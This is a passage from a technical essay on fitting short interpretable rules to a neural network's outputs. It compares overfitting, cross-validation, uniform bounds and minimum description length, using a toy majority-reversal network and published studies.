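For the toy network there is an easy remedy, which is to query each of the 1,024 combinations once. The lookup table is then exact. This is the case in which Jaakkola and colleagues say that overfitting isn't an issue. Their loan data have 68 attributes, which makes about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. At a million queries per second, covering them would take more than nine million years. (Many of these combinations can't occur, since nobody belongs to two employment categories at once, so a careful enumeration would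 be much smaller.)

If the data don't cover every input, predicting the network's outputs on the rest requires an assumption. Domingos gives the example of learning a Boolean function of 100 variables from a million examples. This leaves 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ inputs with unknown answers, and without further assumptions no method can predict them better than a coin flip. Someone who fits a short rule assumes that the network behaves roughly like some short rule on those inputs too. Whether it does depends on the network, and the fact that its outputs are deterministic is not evidence that it does.

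### Short rules that fit by accident

The lookup table for 100 queries has more than a thousand symbols when written as a formula, so any reasonable cap on length excludes it. But overfitting without noise also happens with formulas short enough for a person to read.

Suppose someone queries the toy network 30 times, and exactly one query has x4 to x7 all true. The chance of exactly one such query is about 29%. Suppose also that for this query the majority is "no" and the network outputs "yes". The person has already found the majority formula and now looks for an exception to add to it, in the form

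majority ∨ (four of the attributes x4 to x10, joined by ∧).

There are 35 such formulas, all of length 17. The one with x4 ∧ x5 ∧ x6 ∧ x7 fits all 30 queries. On average, about six of the 34 others also fit all 30. The one with x4 ∧ x8 ∧ x9 ∧ x10 does if those attributes also happen to be true for the exceptional query and are not all true for any other query where the majority is "no".

The correct formula disagrees with the network on 3.1% of all inputs, and the 34 others disagree on between 6.25% and 8.6%. The majority formula makes one mistake on the sample and disagrees with the network on 6.25% of all inputs, so the person may well replace it with a longer formula that makes no mistakes on the sample but more mistakes on the other inputs. This is overfitting in the stricter sense, where a shorter rule does worse on the sample but better on new inputs, and it can happen even though every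 recorded output was correct.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Let D(g) be the share of all inputs on which a rule g disagrees with the network. Among the rules someone is willing to consider, let g* be the one with the lowest D, and let ĝ be the one they actually choose from their sample. Then

D(ĝ) = D(g*) + [D(ĝ) − D(g*)].

The first term is the approximation error and the bracket is the estimation error. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) presents the decomposition in this form. If the person above chooses the exception x4 ∧ x8 ∧ x9 ∧ x10, the total disagreement of 8.6% consists of 3.1% approximation error and 5.5% estimation error. Held-out disagreement estimates the total but not how it divides between the two errors.

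*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) uses a common alternative, which counts only the error above that of the best conceivable classifier. With noisy data labels, even that classifier makes mistakes. When a rule may use all of a network's inputs, the best conceivable classifier is the network itself, which has no disagreement with the target, so the two versions coincide. The 2008 overview also gives "bias" and "variance" as other names for approximation and estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, argue that the two pairs are connected but different, so it is safer to keep the names apart.

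Raising the length cap never increases the approximation error and can lower it, but it usually raises the estimation error because there are more rules to choose from. More queries reduce only the estimation error. With 300 random queries instead of 30, the chance that any of the 34 wrong exceptions fits as well as the correct one is below one in a thousand. Being able to keep querying the network is therefore an advantage over having a fixed set of data labels. But no number of queries will make a formula of length 9 describe the toy network perfectly.

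### When approximation error looks like noise

Now suppose that a person records only x1, x2, x3 and the output. For each of the eight combinations of these attributes, the network outputs the majority answer 15 times out of 16. The person would see the same thing if the network computed the majority and then reversed its answer at random with probability 1/16. So although all ten attributes together determine the output, the three recorded ones determine only its probability.

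The arithmetic for noisy labels then applies. With one query for each of the eight combinations, a formula that copies the eight answers fits perfectly. Its expected disagreement on new inputs is 11.7%, made up of 6.25% approximation error and about 5.5% estimation error. Taking the majority answer from three queries per combination lowers the total to 7.2%.

Short rules are generally in this position. A formula of length 9 can contain at most five attribute symbols, while a network may use hundreds of inputs. The attributes can also be coarser than the inputs. "Long loan" is true for every loan above the median term, but a network may receive the exact number of months and treat 25 months differently from 60. The network can then give different outputs for two applicants with the same yes/no attributes, even if the rule uses every attribute. Enumerating the attribute combinations wouldn't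 solve this, because "above the median" doesn't specify which number of months to give the network.

Noise and approximation error can be treated alike in some theoretical analyses. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, call the error of the best simple rule the "noise level (or approximation error)" and do most of their analysis with that one number. But they prove a better guarantee for the special case of random label noise, where every label is equally likely to be wrong whatever the input.

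The majority formula meets that condition exactly for someone who sees only x1 to x3, but the formula of length 5 doesn't. It disagrees with the network 15 times out of 16 when x1 is false and x2 and x3 are true, and only once in 16 on each of the other seven combinations. The average disagreement is 17.2%, but most of it occurs on that one combination, and someone who looked at the failures would find the pattern.

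Nobody can predict random noise from the recorded attributes, so adding more of them to a rule doesn't help. With the toy network, however, someone can collect the queries where the majority formula fails, compare all ten inputs, and notice that x4 to x7 are true in every case. The search is much harder for networks with many inputs, but something in the input always accounts for the disagreement.

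### How much determinism helps

Learning theorists have asked whether deterministic labels reduce the number of examples needed when no permitted rule is exactly right. The richness of a set of rules is usually measured by d, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. With arbitrary labels, a learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples to get within ε of the best rule. In the first systematic study of deterministic labels, *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*, Ben-David and Urner (2014) showed that about d/ε examples are enough for some sets of rules, while others still need about d/ε². With d = 10 and ε = 5%, that is 200 examples or 4,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

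Twelve years later, Ben-David and colleagues narrowed down what makes the difference, using the diameter K, the largest number of inputs on which two permitted rules give different answers. When K is finite, about K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough, up to logarithms and a term for the required confidence, and some sets of rules require that many.

Their proof that some sets need this many shows how a fixed function can behave like a noisy one. They spread a small probability evenly over many rare inputs and fix the answer to each with a single toss of a slightly biased coin. The best rule gives all these inputs the same answer and is right on slightly more than half of them. Querying the same rare input twice reveals nothing new, so a learner has to find enough different ones to learn which way the coin was biased. Until then, it can't reliably tell whether "yes" or "no" is the better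 answer for the rest.

The diameter K is large for formulas because x1 and ¬x1 differ on every input. It is 1,024 with ten attributes and about 3 × 10²⁰ with 68. For formulas of length up to 7 over 68 attributes, d is at most 43. With ε at 5%, the new bound is more than a billion queries, while the ordinary d/ε² is about 17,000. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect determinism to help with short formulas over 68 attributes.

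Even where determinism helps, it may not help someone who wants a readable rule. The method that Ben-David and colleagues analyse returns the best-fitting rule and a memorised list of every sampled answer that contradicts it. A formula with thousands of listed exceptions is no longer short, so someone who wants a short formula needs a learner that returns one of the permitted rules. Ben-David and Urner also found sets of rules where any such learner needs d/ε² examples, while a learner free to return anything needs about d/ε.

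### Yes/no outputs and probabilities

All of this assumes that the network outputs only "yes" or "no", called a hard output. Many classifiers first compute a probability and then output "yes" if it is above 50%. The probability is also a deterministic target, and fitting a surrogate to it preserves information that the hard output loses, since 51% and 99% both become "yes".

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, fit decision trees to a random forest's class probabilities and compare the two models by both probabilities and predicted classes. They note that a further split can reflect a real difference in probability without changing the predicted class. Such a split adds true information about the forest but doesn't improve the tree's fidelity when fidelity is measured as the share of matching predicted classes.

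Sampling each label from the network's output probability introduces real label noise. If the network gives an input an 80% probability of "yes", a fifth of its sampled labels will be "no" on average, and even a perfect rule will appear wrong that often on that input. Recording the probability itself, or applying a fixed threshold to it, avoids this.

### Accidents in the queries and accidents in the network

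A rule fitted to a network can pick up accidental patterns from the sampled queries, the network's training data, and errors in the original labels. The exception x4 ∧ x8 ∧ x9 ∧ x10 came from the sampled queries, and the toy network has no such exception. The network can learn accidental patterns from the other two sources before anyone fits a rule to it.

Suppose the correct decision is always the majority of x1, x2 and x3, but a clerk entered the wrong decision for the training cases in which x4 to x7 were all true. A network trained on these records could learn the reversal. Ben-David and colleagues mention a 2016 result that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are completely random. The network could also learn the reversal from correctly recorded decisions, if the few training cases with x4 to x7 all true happened to be unusual. Either way,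 the formula of length 36 has 100% fidelity and 93.75% accuracy, and the majority formula has 93.75% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

Whether the longer formula overfits depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict correct decisions should prefer the majority formula, and could reasonably say that the longer one copies the network's overfitting. But a description of what the network does needs to include the reversal, especially if the reversal is a mistake.

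Zhou and colleagues want trees that capture the teacher model "in so far as it relates to the underlying signal in the data" without copying artefacts of its training set. They generate enough queries to make the choice of splits repeatable, and they deal with the training-set artefacts separately, using a stopping rule based on the teacher's variance. In one simulation, their trees agreed with the random forest on about 95% of new inputs, and they remark that larger trees could raise the agreement slightly by "overfitting" the forest (the quotation marks are theirs). Those larger trees would describe the forest better, because they would match it more closely on inputs that were not used to fit them.

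A rule meant to describe a network's behaviour overfits only when it fits accidents of the sampled queries. Fresh queries to the same network can reveal this overfitting, but not the mistakes the network learned from its training data or from wrong labels, because the network repeats those mistakes in its new answers. Finding them requires correct labels from another source, or at least a second network trained on different data.

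## What cross-validation measures and which length it selects

Premise 3 is that held-out disagreement estimates how often the rule and the network will disagree on new inputs. This holds without qualification for a single rule chosen first and then scored on fresh inputs from the same source. Cross-validation is more complicated because it scores several rules for each length, compares the lengths, and then fits a new rule that it never scores. This makes the estimate somewhat less precise, though extra queries can restore most of the lost precision. Extra queries also change which length is selected, and this is the main difference between describing a network and fitting data labels.

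### One fixed rule and fresh queries

Take a rule g that disagrees with the network on a share D(g) of all inputs. Someone draws n new inputs, queries the network on each, and finds disagreement on a share D̂(g) of them. Each query has probability D(g) of being a disagreement, so D̂(g) is right on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far off it can be:

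P(|D̂(g) − D(g)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of two percentage points (ε = 0.02) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), n is about 4,600 queries. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network or the length of the rule, so this is enough for any network and any rule. Fewer are often enough, since the usual normal approximation gives about 2,400 queries in the worst case and about 540 if the rule disagrees with the network on 6% of inputs.

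### Which rule the score belongs to

The K-fold procedure from the first section scores each length cap using formulas fitted to part of the data, but the person reports a formula fitted to all of it. With 100 queries, five parts and ten caps, the scores come from 50 formulas, each fitted to 80 queries. The reported formula is a 51st, fitted to all 100 queries, and it may differ from the other 50.

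The score for a cap therefore estimates an average over formulas. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, define the target as the expected loss on a held-out case when the model is fitted to m other cases, averaged over both the fitting sample and the held-out case. Here m is 80. Formulas fitted to 80 queries are usually a little worse than formulas fitted to 100, so the score tends to make the procedure look slightly worse than it is. It can still make the particular formula the person reports look better than it is.

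Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many hypothetical datasets better than it estimates the error of the model fitted to the actual one. Given the input values, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of that model's true error. Their proof needs random noise in the outcomes, which a network's outputs don't have, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly. But whatever the target is, the formulas that cross-validation scores can still differ from the one reported.

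The toy network from the previous section reverses the majority of three attributes when four others are all true. Suppose again that only one of 30 queries has all four attributes true, and that the majority for this query is "no", so the network outputs "yes". The candidates are the majority formula, which has length 9, and the 35 formulas of length 17 that add an exception to it. With five parts of six queries each, the exceptional query is left out exactly once. In that round, the majority formula fits the other 24 queries perfectly, so a search that prefers the shorter of two equally good formulas returns it under either cap. That formula gets the exceptional query wrong.

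In the other four rounds, the exceptional query is among the 24, and a cap of 17 lets the search add an exception that fits it, possibly a different one each time. But the majority formula already makes no mistakes on the left-out queries in these rounds, so an added exception can't improve on it, and a wrong one can do worse. Length 17 therefore never scores better than length 9. If ties go to the shorter formula, cross-validation selects the majority formula and prevents the overfitting described in the previous section.

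Cross-validation doesn't select the correct exception either. No split puts the same query in both the fitting part and the left-out part, so a pattern that occurs only once in the sample can't improve the score.

### A bound for every short formula at once

Held-out data would be unnecessary if disagreement on the fitting sample were close to true disagreement for every formula the search could return. Counting the formulas shows when this is true.

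Jaakkola and colleagues write formulas for the solver without brackets, putting each connective after the parts it joins. The loan formula becomes

overdrawn, long loan, ∧, ¬, manager, ∨.

With k attributes and three connectives, each position in a formula holds one of k + 3 symbols. If we pad shorter formulas to length ℓ with a blank symbol, there are at most (k + 4)^ℓ formulas of length up to ℓ. This is an overestimate, because many of these strings aren't valid formulas and many others are equivalent to each other.

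Hoeffding's inequality gives each formula a chance of at most 2 exp(−2nε²) of scoring more than ε away from its true disagreement. The chance that any of them does so is at most the sum, 2(k + 4)^ℓ exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, sample disagreement and true disagreement differ for every formula by at most

ε = √[(ℓ ln(k + 4) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

The table gives this margin for the 68 attributes of the loan data, with δ = 0.05.

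| Length up to | 500 queries | 5,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.054 | 0.017 |
| 17 | 0.28 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| 36 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.040 |

With 500 queries, the bound limits a length-6 formula with 10% disagreement on the sample to at most 27% disagreement on new inputs. The true gap is usually much smaller, so people measure it on held-out data instead of relying on the bound. With 50,000 queries, the limit for the same formula falls to 11.7%, and calculating it requires no held-out data.

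Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, used this kind of counting to decide how many queries to make. Their surrogates are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. For a margin of 5% at 95% confidence, they used between 333 and 365 queries, depending on the black box. They needed so few because they assumed that some diagram in the permitted class matches the black box exactly. Without that assumption, their formula gives about 14,000 queries instead of 333. They also warn that a surrogate can be close to the best in its class and still be far from the black box, since the class may contain no close match.

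### The winner's score is too low

Choosing the cap with the lowest score brings back the bias that affected the 2023 test errors. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on when to accept model updates, describes the same bias in validation scores.

With ten candidate lengths, the same kind of bound limits the damage. If someone scores ten already fitted formulas on 300 validation queries, then with 95% probability all ten scores are within

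√[ln(2 × 10 / 0.05) / (2 × 300)] ≈ 0.10

of the truth. With 30,000 validation queries, the margin is 0.01. The average bias is smaller than this. According to *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), it is of the order of σ√(2 ln M / T) for M candidates and T validation cases, where σ is the spread of the individual losses. For ten formulas with 12% disagreement each, that comes to about 4 percentage points with 300 queries and 0.4 with 30,000. The formulas also agree with each other on most inputs, so their scores rise and fall together, which lowers the bias further.

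The candidate with the lowest cross-validation error can also be the wrong choice, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 cases and used four-fold cross-validation to tune a classifier's settings step by step. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted the settings to chance features of the sample. This is overfitting in the stricter sense, but it occurs in choosing the settings rather than in fitting the classifier.

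In another of their experiments, they chose the model using a single validation set. Different random sets of 64 cases led to models ranging from severely underfitted to severely overfitted, while sets of 256 cases gave choices much closer to the best one. The number of settings mattered too. On most of 13 benchmark datasets, a classifier with one scale setting for all attributes had significantly lower test error than a version with a separate setting for each attribute, although the second version can do everything the first can. On heart-disease data, the error was 16.7% with one setting and 22.8% with separate settings. Choosing a rule length means choosing a single whole number, which leaves much less room for the choice itself to overfit.

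Later work confirms the effect and suggests that it is usually mild. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs. They define overtuning as ending a search with settings that do worse on test data than settings the search ranked first earlier. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs, leaving out those in which tuning hardly improved anything. In about 10%, the final settings were worse than the default or the first ones tried. In a closer analysis of one collection, going from 500 to 5,000 cases lowered the odds of overtuning by about 47%, and replacing a single held-out set with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation lowered them by about 38%. Many of these runs tried hundreds of settings, so a comparison of ten rule lengths should be less prone to overtuning.

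If someone looks at the scores, redefines the attributes and starts again, the comparison is no longer among just ten lengths. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) requires either candidate classes that are independent of earlier results on the validation set or fresh data.

One remedy for the biased score is to test the reported formula on a final untouched sample, like the holdout data in the 2024 experiments. The formula is fixed before the sample is used, so the 4,600-query calculation applies. This also solves the problem that cross-validation scores formulas other than the reported one. Cawley and Talbot instead recommend repeating the whole choice of settings inside each fold of an outer cross-validation. When they chose the settings once on all the data and cross-validated afterwards, the estimated error was too low on all 13 datasets,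 by 0.02 to 1.2 percentage points.

When the amount of labelled data is fixed, setting aside a final sample leaves fewer cases for fitting. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which reserving a separate set for the last selection step made the resulting models worse, and they attribute this to the loss of data. If a network takes little compute to query, someone describing it can make 4,600 more queries for the final sample and keep all the existing cases for fitting.

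### More queries, longer rules

The ease of querying a network also affects the length that cross-validation selects. Suppose a bank's correct decision is always the majority of x1, x2 and x3, but a clerk gets one decision in 16 wrong at random. The majority formula has length 9 and is wrong on 6.25% of the bank's records. A longer formula can't do better on new records, because nothing in an application predicts the clerk's mistakes. Cross-validation on 100,000 records would still favour length 9, apart from small chance differences.

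The toy network also differs from the majority on 6.25% of inputs, but here a formula of length 36 gets every input right. Whether the search finds it depends on the number of queries. The search returns the formula with the lowest sample disagreement. Its true disagreement is at most the best possible for its length plus twice the uniform margin, because the margin can flatter the chosen formula and count against the best one. With ten attributes and δ = 0.05, this gives the following guarantees:

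| Random queries | Length 1 | Length 5 | Length 9 | Length 17 | Length 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 36% | 30% | 34% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 23% | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 19% | 9% | 6% | 4% |

The network is the same in all three rows, but the length with the best guarantee is 9 in the first, 17 in the second and 36 in the third.

These are worst-case figures, and in practice length 36 overtakes length 9 with far fewer queries. Some formula of length 36 matches the network exactly, so the search will find one that fits the whole sample, and the stronger Occam bound from the section on data labels applies. With 14³⁶ strings to count, about 1,570 queries are enough to ensure with 95% probability that any formula of length up to 36 that fits them all disagrees with the network on at most 6.25% of inputs. Five-fold cross-validation fits each formula to four fifths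 of the queries, so the total needed is about 1,960. About twice as many are needed to do at least as well as the best formula of length 17, which disagrees on 3.1% of inputs. After about 10,200 random queries, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes all 1,024 combinations, in which case any formula that fits the sample is exact.

A person who already suspected the right form would need far fewer queries. Suppose the only candidates of length 36 were the 35 formulas that each reverse the majority when a particular four of the variables x4 to x10 are all true. Then 100 queries would rule out all the wrong ones with about 98% probability.

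The formula of length 36 describes the network better on inputs that nobody has queried, so cross-validation is right to select it, and this is not overfitting. But on ordinary data, avoiding overfitting also tended to produce short formulas. Jaakkola and colleagues report that in the cases they studied, overfitting "sets natural, small bounds for classifier length". With a network, those bounds depend on the query budget. As the budget grows, estimation error shrinks at every length, so the selected length can keep rising towards that of a formula equivalent to the network.

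With more records, cross-validation would also select longer rules for data labels if the true pattern were long, and the study of 52,119 headache cases may be an example. But a file of records has a fixed size, and labels that vary among identical cases limit what extra length can achieve. The number of queries to a network is a choice, so two people could draw queries from the same source, one making 500 and the other 50,000, and report formulas of very different lengths. Neither could treat the length as a measure of how complicated the network is.

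In practice, search time may limit the sample size before queries run out. In Torfah and colleagues' method, the solver's problem grows in proportion to the number of queries, and the time to solve it can grow faster. For a network that predicts loan decisions, their slowest search took 387 seconds with 365 queries and 1,299 seconds with 608. Cross-validation repeats the search at each length for every fold. If queries are plentiful, a single split into a fitting sample and a large validation sample serves the same purpose with one search per length.

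### Limiting length for the reader

A rule that people have to read needs some limit on its length besides held-out disagreement. A common choice is the one-standard-error rule, which Breiman and colleagues introduced for decision trees in 1984. It picks the simplest model whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) recommends simplifying beyond the point of best prediction when the goal is a simple model for description, which is also the purpose of a surrogate.

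In the first section's invented example, network B's held-out disagreement was 12% at length 8 and 10% at length 16, measured on 100 applications. The standard error of the 10% is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The 12% at length 8 is within 3 points of the 10%, so the one-standard-error rule selects length 8. If 10,000 applications gave the same percentages, the standard error would be 0.3 points and the rule would select length 16. For the toy network, the rule selects the exact formula once the search finds it. That formula makes no held-out mistakes, so its estimated standard error is zero, and every shorter formula makes at least one mistake.

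The one-standard-error rule therefore delays the growth in length without stopping it. *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019) reports a simulation of the rule for the lasso, a method that drops attributes from linear models. The rule chose models half the size of those with minimum error, and had the same effect as training on about 23% of the data. For a surrogate, a delay of that size would be like discarding three out of four queries, which someone who can run many queries can make up for.

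The size of the tolerance is also arbitrary. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compares it to the 5% significance level, a convention not derived from first principles, and notes that a one-sided test at that level would correspond to about 1.6 standard errors instead of one.

*Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) reports an apparently opposite problem in choosing how many resonances to include in a model of nuclear data. As the data grew, the rule became more biased towards models that were too simple. The two observations are compatible because the tolerance shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, while the estimation error it guards against can shrink faster. The rule can therefore select a length that is too short for the best prediction, even as that length increases with more data.

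The standard error of a single score is also the wrong measure for comparing two formulas scored on the same inputs. Suppose that on 1,000 held-out queries a long formula is wrong 110 times, and a shorter one is wrong on the same 110 queries and 8 more. The standard error of the first score is about 1 percentage point, so the one-standard-error rule accepts the shorter formula. But the difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of only 0.28, so the longer formula is almost certainly more accurate. The 2026 paper on nuclear data uses a modified rule based on such differences. This improves predictions of the network but weakens the preference for short formulas, and someone who wants a short description might reasonably accept 8 more mistakes in 1,000.

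A fixed cap on length is simpler and does not depend on the query budget. Suppose someone sets the cap at 9 because they think readers can cope with formulas of that length. More queries then bring the toy network's formula closer to the best one within the cap, which has 6.25% disagreement with the network. This remaining disagreement is approximation error, which can be measured on a final sample and reported next to the formula. With a low cap and a large budget, the uniform bound shows that overfitting almost disappears, so cross-validation has little left to prevent. The weakness of a cap is that someone has to choose it without knowing how much accuracy it will sacrifice. A cap of 8, for example, would exclude the majority formula, which has length 9.

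Torfah and colleagues compute the whole trade-off and then let the user choose. One of their black boxes decides when an aircraft can trust its camera while taxiing. It is itself a decision tree, but their method uses only its inputs and outputs. They score each diagram for its agreement with the sampled outputs and for explainability, which is higher for small diagrams and for conditions the user prefers. One diagram has 94% agreement and an explainability of 0.71, and another has 90% and 0.89. A user who sees both can decide whether four more percentage points of agreement are worth the lower explainability. Held-out disagreement can measure how closely a rule matches the black box, but the person who will use the rule has to decide how much readability matters.

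### When queries or realistic inputs are scarce

Some networks are hard to query many times. A provider may charge for each answer or limit their number, and a network that controls physical equipment may need a real test for every output. Even when answers are free and unlimited, realistic inputs may be few. A bank with 1,000 past applications can also query its network on invented ones, but those don't come from the same distribution as real applications. Jaakkola and colleagues advise cross-validating in cases like this, where nobody knows the input distribution exactly and a sample has to stand in for it.

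Cross-validation is useful here for the same reasons as with ordinary labels. If the bank fits a formula to 800 of its 1,000 applications and tests it on the other 200, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points. Cross-validation scores all 1,000, which would give a margin of about 4 points if the scores were independent.

They aren't quite independent, because each application also helps to fit the formulas that the others test. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 cases and 1,000 attributes, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals had to be about 1.6 times as wide to be reliable. That setting is extreme, but 100 queries on 68 attributes isn't very far from it.

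How the cases are split also matters. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, for a given size of fitting sample, K-fold cross-validation has the lowest possible variance to a first approximation, because it scores every case equally often. Repeated random splitting, which Jaakkola and colleagues used in 2023, adds noise because it scores some cases more often than others by chance. Someone with few inputs could therefore do better with K folds, repeated over several random divisions. They could also choose the length inside each fold, as Cawley and Talbot recommend, instead of setting aside a final sample.

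Cross-validation helps little when there are very few queries. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) used it to choose among prompts, the instructions given to a language model, with only five labelled examples. The models tested, GPT-3 and smaller ones, have long been superseded, but the difficulty comes mainly from having five examples. The selected prompts closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, the selected prompt had about a 56% chance of beating a randomly chosen one, and about a quarter of the time it lost around 13 percentage points of accuracy. If a rule is fitted to five outputs of a network, each mistake changes its cross-validation score by 20 percentage points, so the scores for different lengths can differ only in steps of that size.

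## Choosing length by minimum description length

Cross-validation needs queries for scoring as well as fitting, which is a handicap when there are few of them. The minimum description length (MDL) principle uses every query for fitting and selects the rule that gives the shortest complete record of the network's outputs.

### Paying for exceptions

Suppose Ann and Ben both have a list of n inputs, but only Ann has the network's outputs. She could send him the outputs at one bit each, or she could send a rule and a list of the inputs on which it is wrong. Ben would then apply the rule and flip its answers on the listed inputs to recover every output. This second method is a two-part code, and its length is the bits for the rule plus the bits for the exceptions.

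If the rule is wrong on k inputs, there are C(n, k) possible lists of exceptions, so naming the right one takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. This is roughly nH(k/n), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Ben also needs to know k, which takes at most log₂(n + 1) bits to encode. This number of bits is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect which rule is chosen.

A longer rule is chosen only if it saves more bits on exceptions than its extra symbols add. Accidental patterns rarely save that much, because there are few short messages. If the outputs were coin tosses, the chance that some two-part message is at least s bits shorter than the plain list would be at most 2⁻ˢ.

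An earlier example had 100 coin-toss labels and 68 irrelevant attributes, one of which would probably match at least 60 labels. With 68 attributes and three connectives, naming that attribute takes 6.1 bits. Listing 40 exceptions among 100 cases takes 93.5 bits, and stating that there are 40 takes another 6.7. The total is 106 bits, against 100 for the plain list, so Ann can tell without held-out data that sending no rule is better.

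### The toy network in bits

The toy network outputs the majority of x1, x2 and x3, reversed when x4 to x7 are all true. Formulas about it use 13 symbols, ten attributes and three connectives, so each symbol costs log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. (If each connective comes before the parts it joins, Ben can tell where the formula ends, and Ann needs no symbol to mark the end.) A formula of length ℓ that disagrees with the network on a share D of inputs therefore has an expected total of about

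3.7ℓ + nH(D).

| Length | Bits for the rule | Total, 40 queries | Total, 100 queries | Total, 300 queries | Total, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | **38** | 89 | 261 | 861 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 45 | 85 | 217 | 680 |
| 9 | 33.3 | 47 | **67** | 135 | 371 |
| 17 | 62.9 | 71 | 83 | **123** | 264 |
| 36 | 133.2 | 133 | 133 | 133 | **133** |

Length 1 gives the shortest total below about 57 queries, length 9 from there to about 217, length 17 up to about 350, and length 36 above that. Length 5 never gives the shortest total. The exact formula's total becomes shorter than the majority formula's at about 296 queries, but by then length 17 has a shorter total than either.

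The selected length grows with the query budget, as it does under cross-validation, because the number of bits needed to encode the exceptions grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the number needed to encode the rule stays the same. Going from length 9 to length 17 adds 29.6 bits to the rule however many queries there are. It saves 0.137 bits per query on exceptions, so the longer rule gives a shorter total description once there are at least 217 queries.

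With few queries, minimum description length tends to select rules that are too short. In the earlier sample of 30 queries, exactly one has x4 to x7 all true. Adding an accidental exception to the majority formula adds 29.6 bits and removes one mistake, which would take only 4.9 bits to list, so the method correctly leaves the exception out. But x1 alone would have about 8 mistakes and a total of about 26 bits, which is less than the majority formula's 38, so the method selects x1. That rule disagrees with the network on 28.1% of inputs, compared with only 6.25% for the majority formula.

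The thresholds also depend on the language for writing rules. Suppose Ann and Ben add a fourteenth symbol that means "at least two of the next three". The majority formula then takes four symbols, or 15.2 bits, and overtakes x1 at about 22 queries instead of 57, even though the network is the same. People who find "at least two of these three" easy to read have a good reason to add the symbol, but they should choose the language before they see the outputs. Otherwise they could invent a one-symbol name for whatever formula happens to fit.

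### Rule lists chosen by compression

In *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, Proença and van Leeuwen (2019) implemented the principle as Classy, a method for learning rule lists. A rule list is a chain of "if ... else if ... else" rules in which the first rule whose conditions hold determines the prediction. Each rule in Classy gives a probability for every class, so a case can fit a rule more or less well, and Classy needs no separate list of exceptions.

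Classy encodes a rule list by writing the number of rules, then the number of conditions in each rule, then the conditions themselves. It writes whole numbers in a standard code in which the number of bits grows slowly as the numbers get larger. Each condition takes log₂(number of attributes) bits. For the labels, the code starts with a count of one for every class, encodes each label using the probabilities implied by the current counts, and then updates the counts, so common labels soon take fewer bits.

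One example dataset has 101 animals, 35 yes/no attributes and seven classes. The rule list is roughly this: if an animal has no backbone, it is an invertebrate or bug; otherwise, if it doesn't breathe, it is almost certainly a fish; otherwise, if it has feathers, it is a bird; otherwise, if it doesn't produce milk, it is a reptile or amphibian; otherwise, it is a mammal. These four rules and the default take 31 bits and the labels take another 110, for a total of 141. With no rules, the same code would need about 255 bits for the labels. The list classifies 87% of test cases correctly.

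Trying every possible list would take too long, so Classy builds one greedily. It starts with only the default answer and adds the rule that saves the most bits per case covered. It then sets the covered cases aside and repeats until no candidate saves any bits. The user doesn't have to set a length or reserve validation data.

Proença and van Leeuwen tested Classy on 17 labelled datasets. The table compares Classy with C5.0, a widely used decision tree learner, on six of them.

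| Dataset | Cases | Conditions, Classy | Conditions, C5.0 | Accuracy, Classy | Accuracy, C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 155 | 1 | 38 | 83% | 79% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 21 | 254 | 98% | 94% |
| Waveform | 5,000 | 65 | 683 | 75% | 76% |
| Handwritten digits | 10,992 | 221 | 2,934 | 92% | 96% |
| Chess | 28,056 | 483 | 48,826 | 50% | 78% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 114 | 630 | 85% | 85% |

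The counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a question near the top of a tree counts once for every leaf below it. Even so, the lists are far shorter, usually with little loss of accuracy. Across all the datasets, Classy used significantly fewer conditions than C5.0, and most differences in predictive performance between Classy and the other rule and tree learners were not significant.

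Chess is the exception, with 18 classes and a loss of 28 percentage points. This loss may be due to the limits on candidate rules rather than to the description-length code. In these runs, Classy could only use rules with at most four conditions that covered a minimum share of a class. When the researchers admitted rarer patterns, the chess lists grew longer and both compressed and predicted the labels better.

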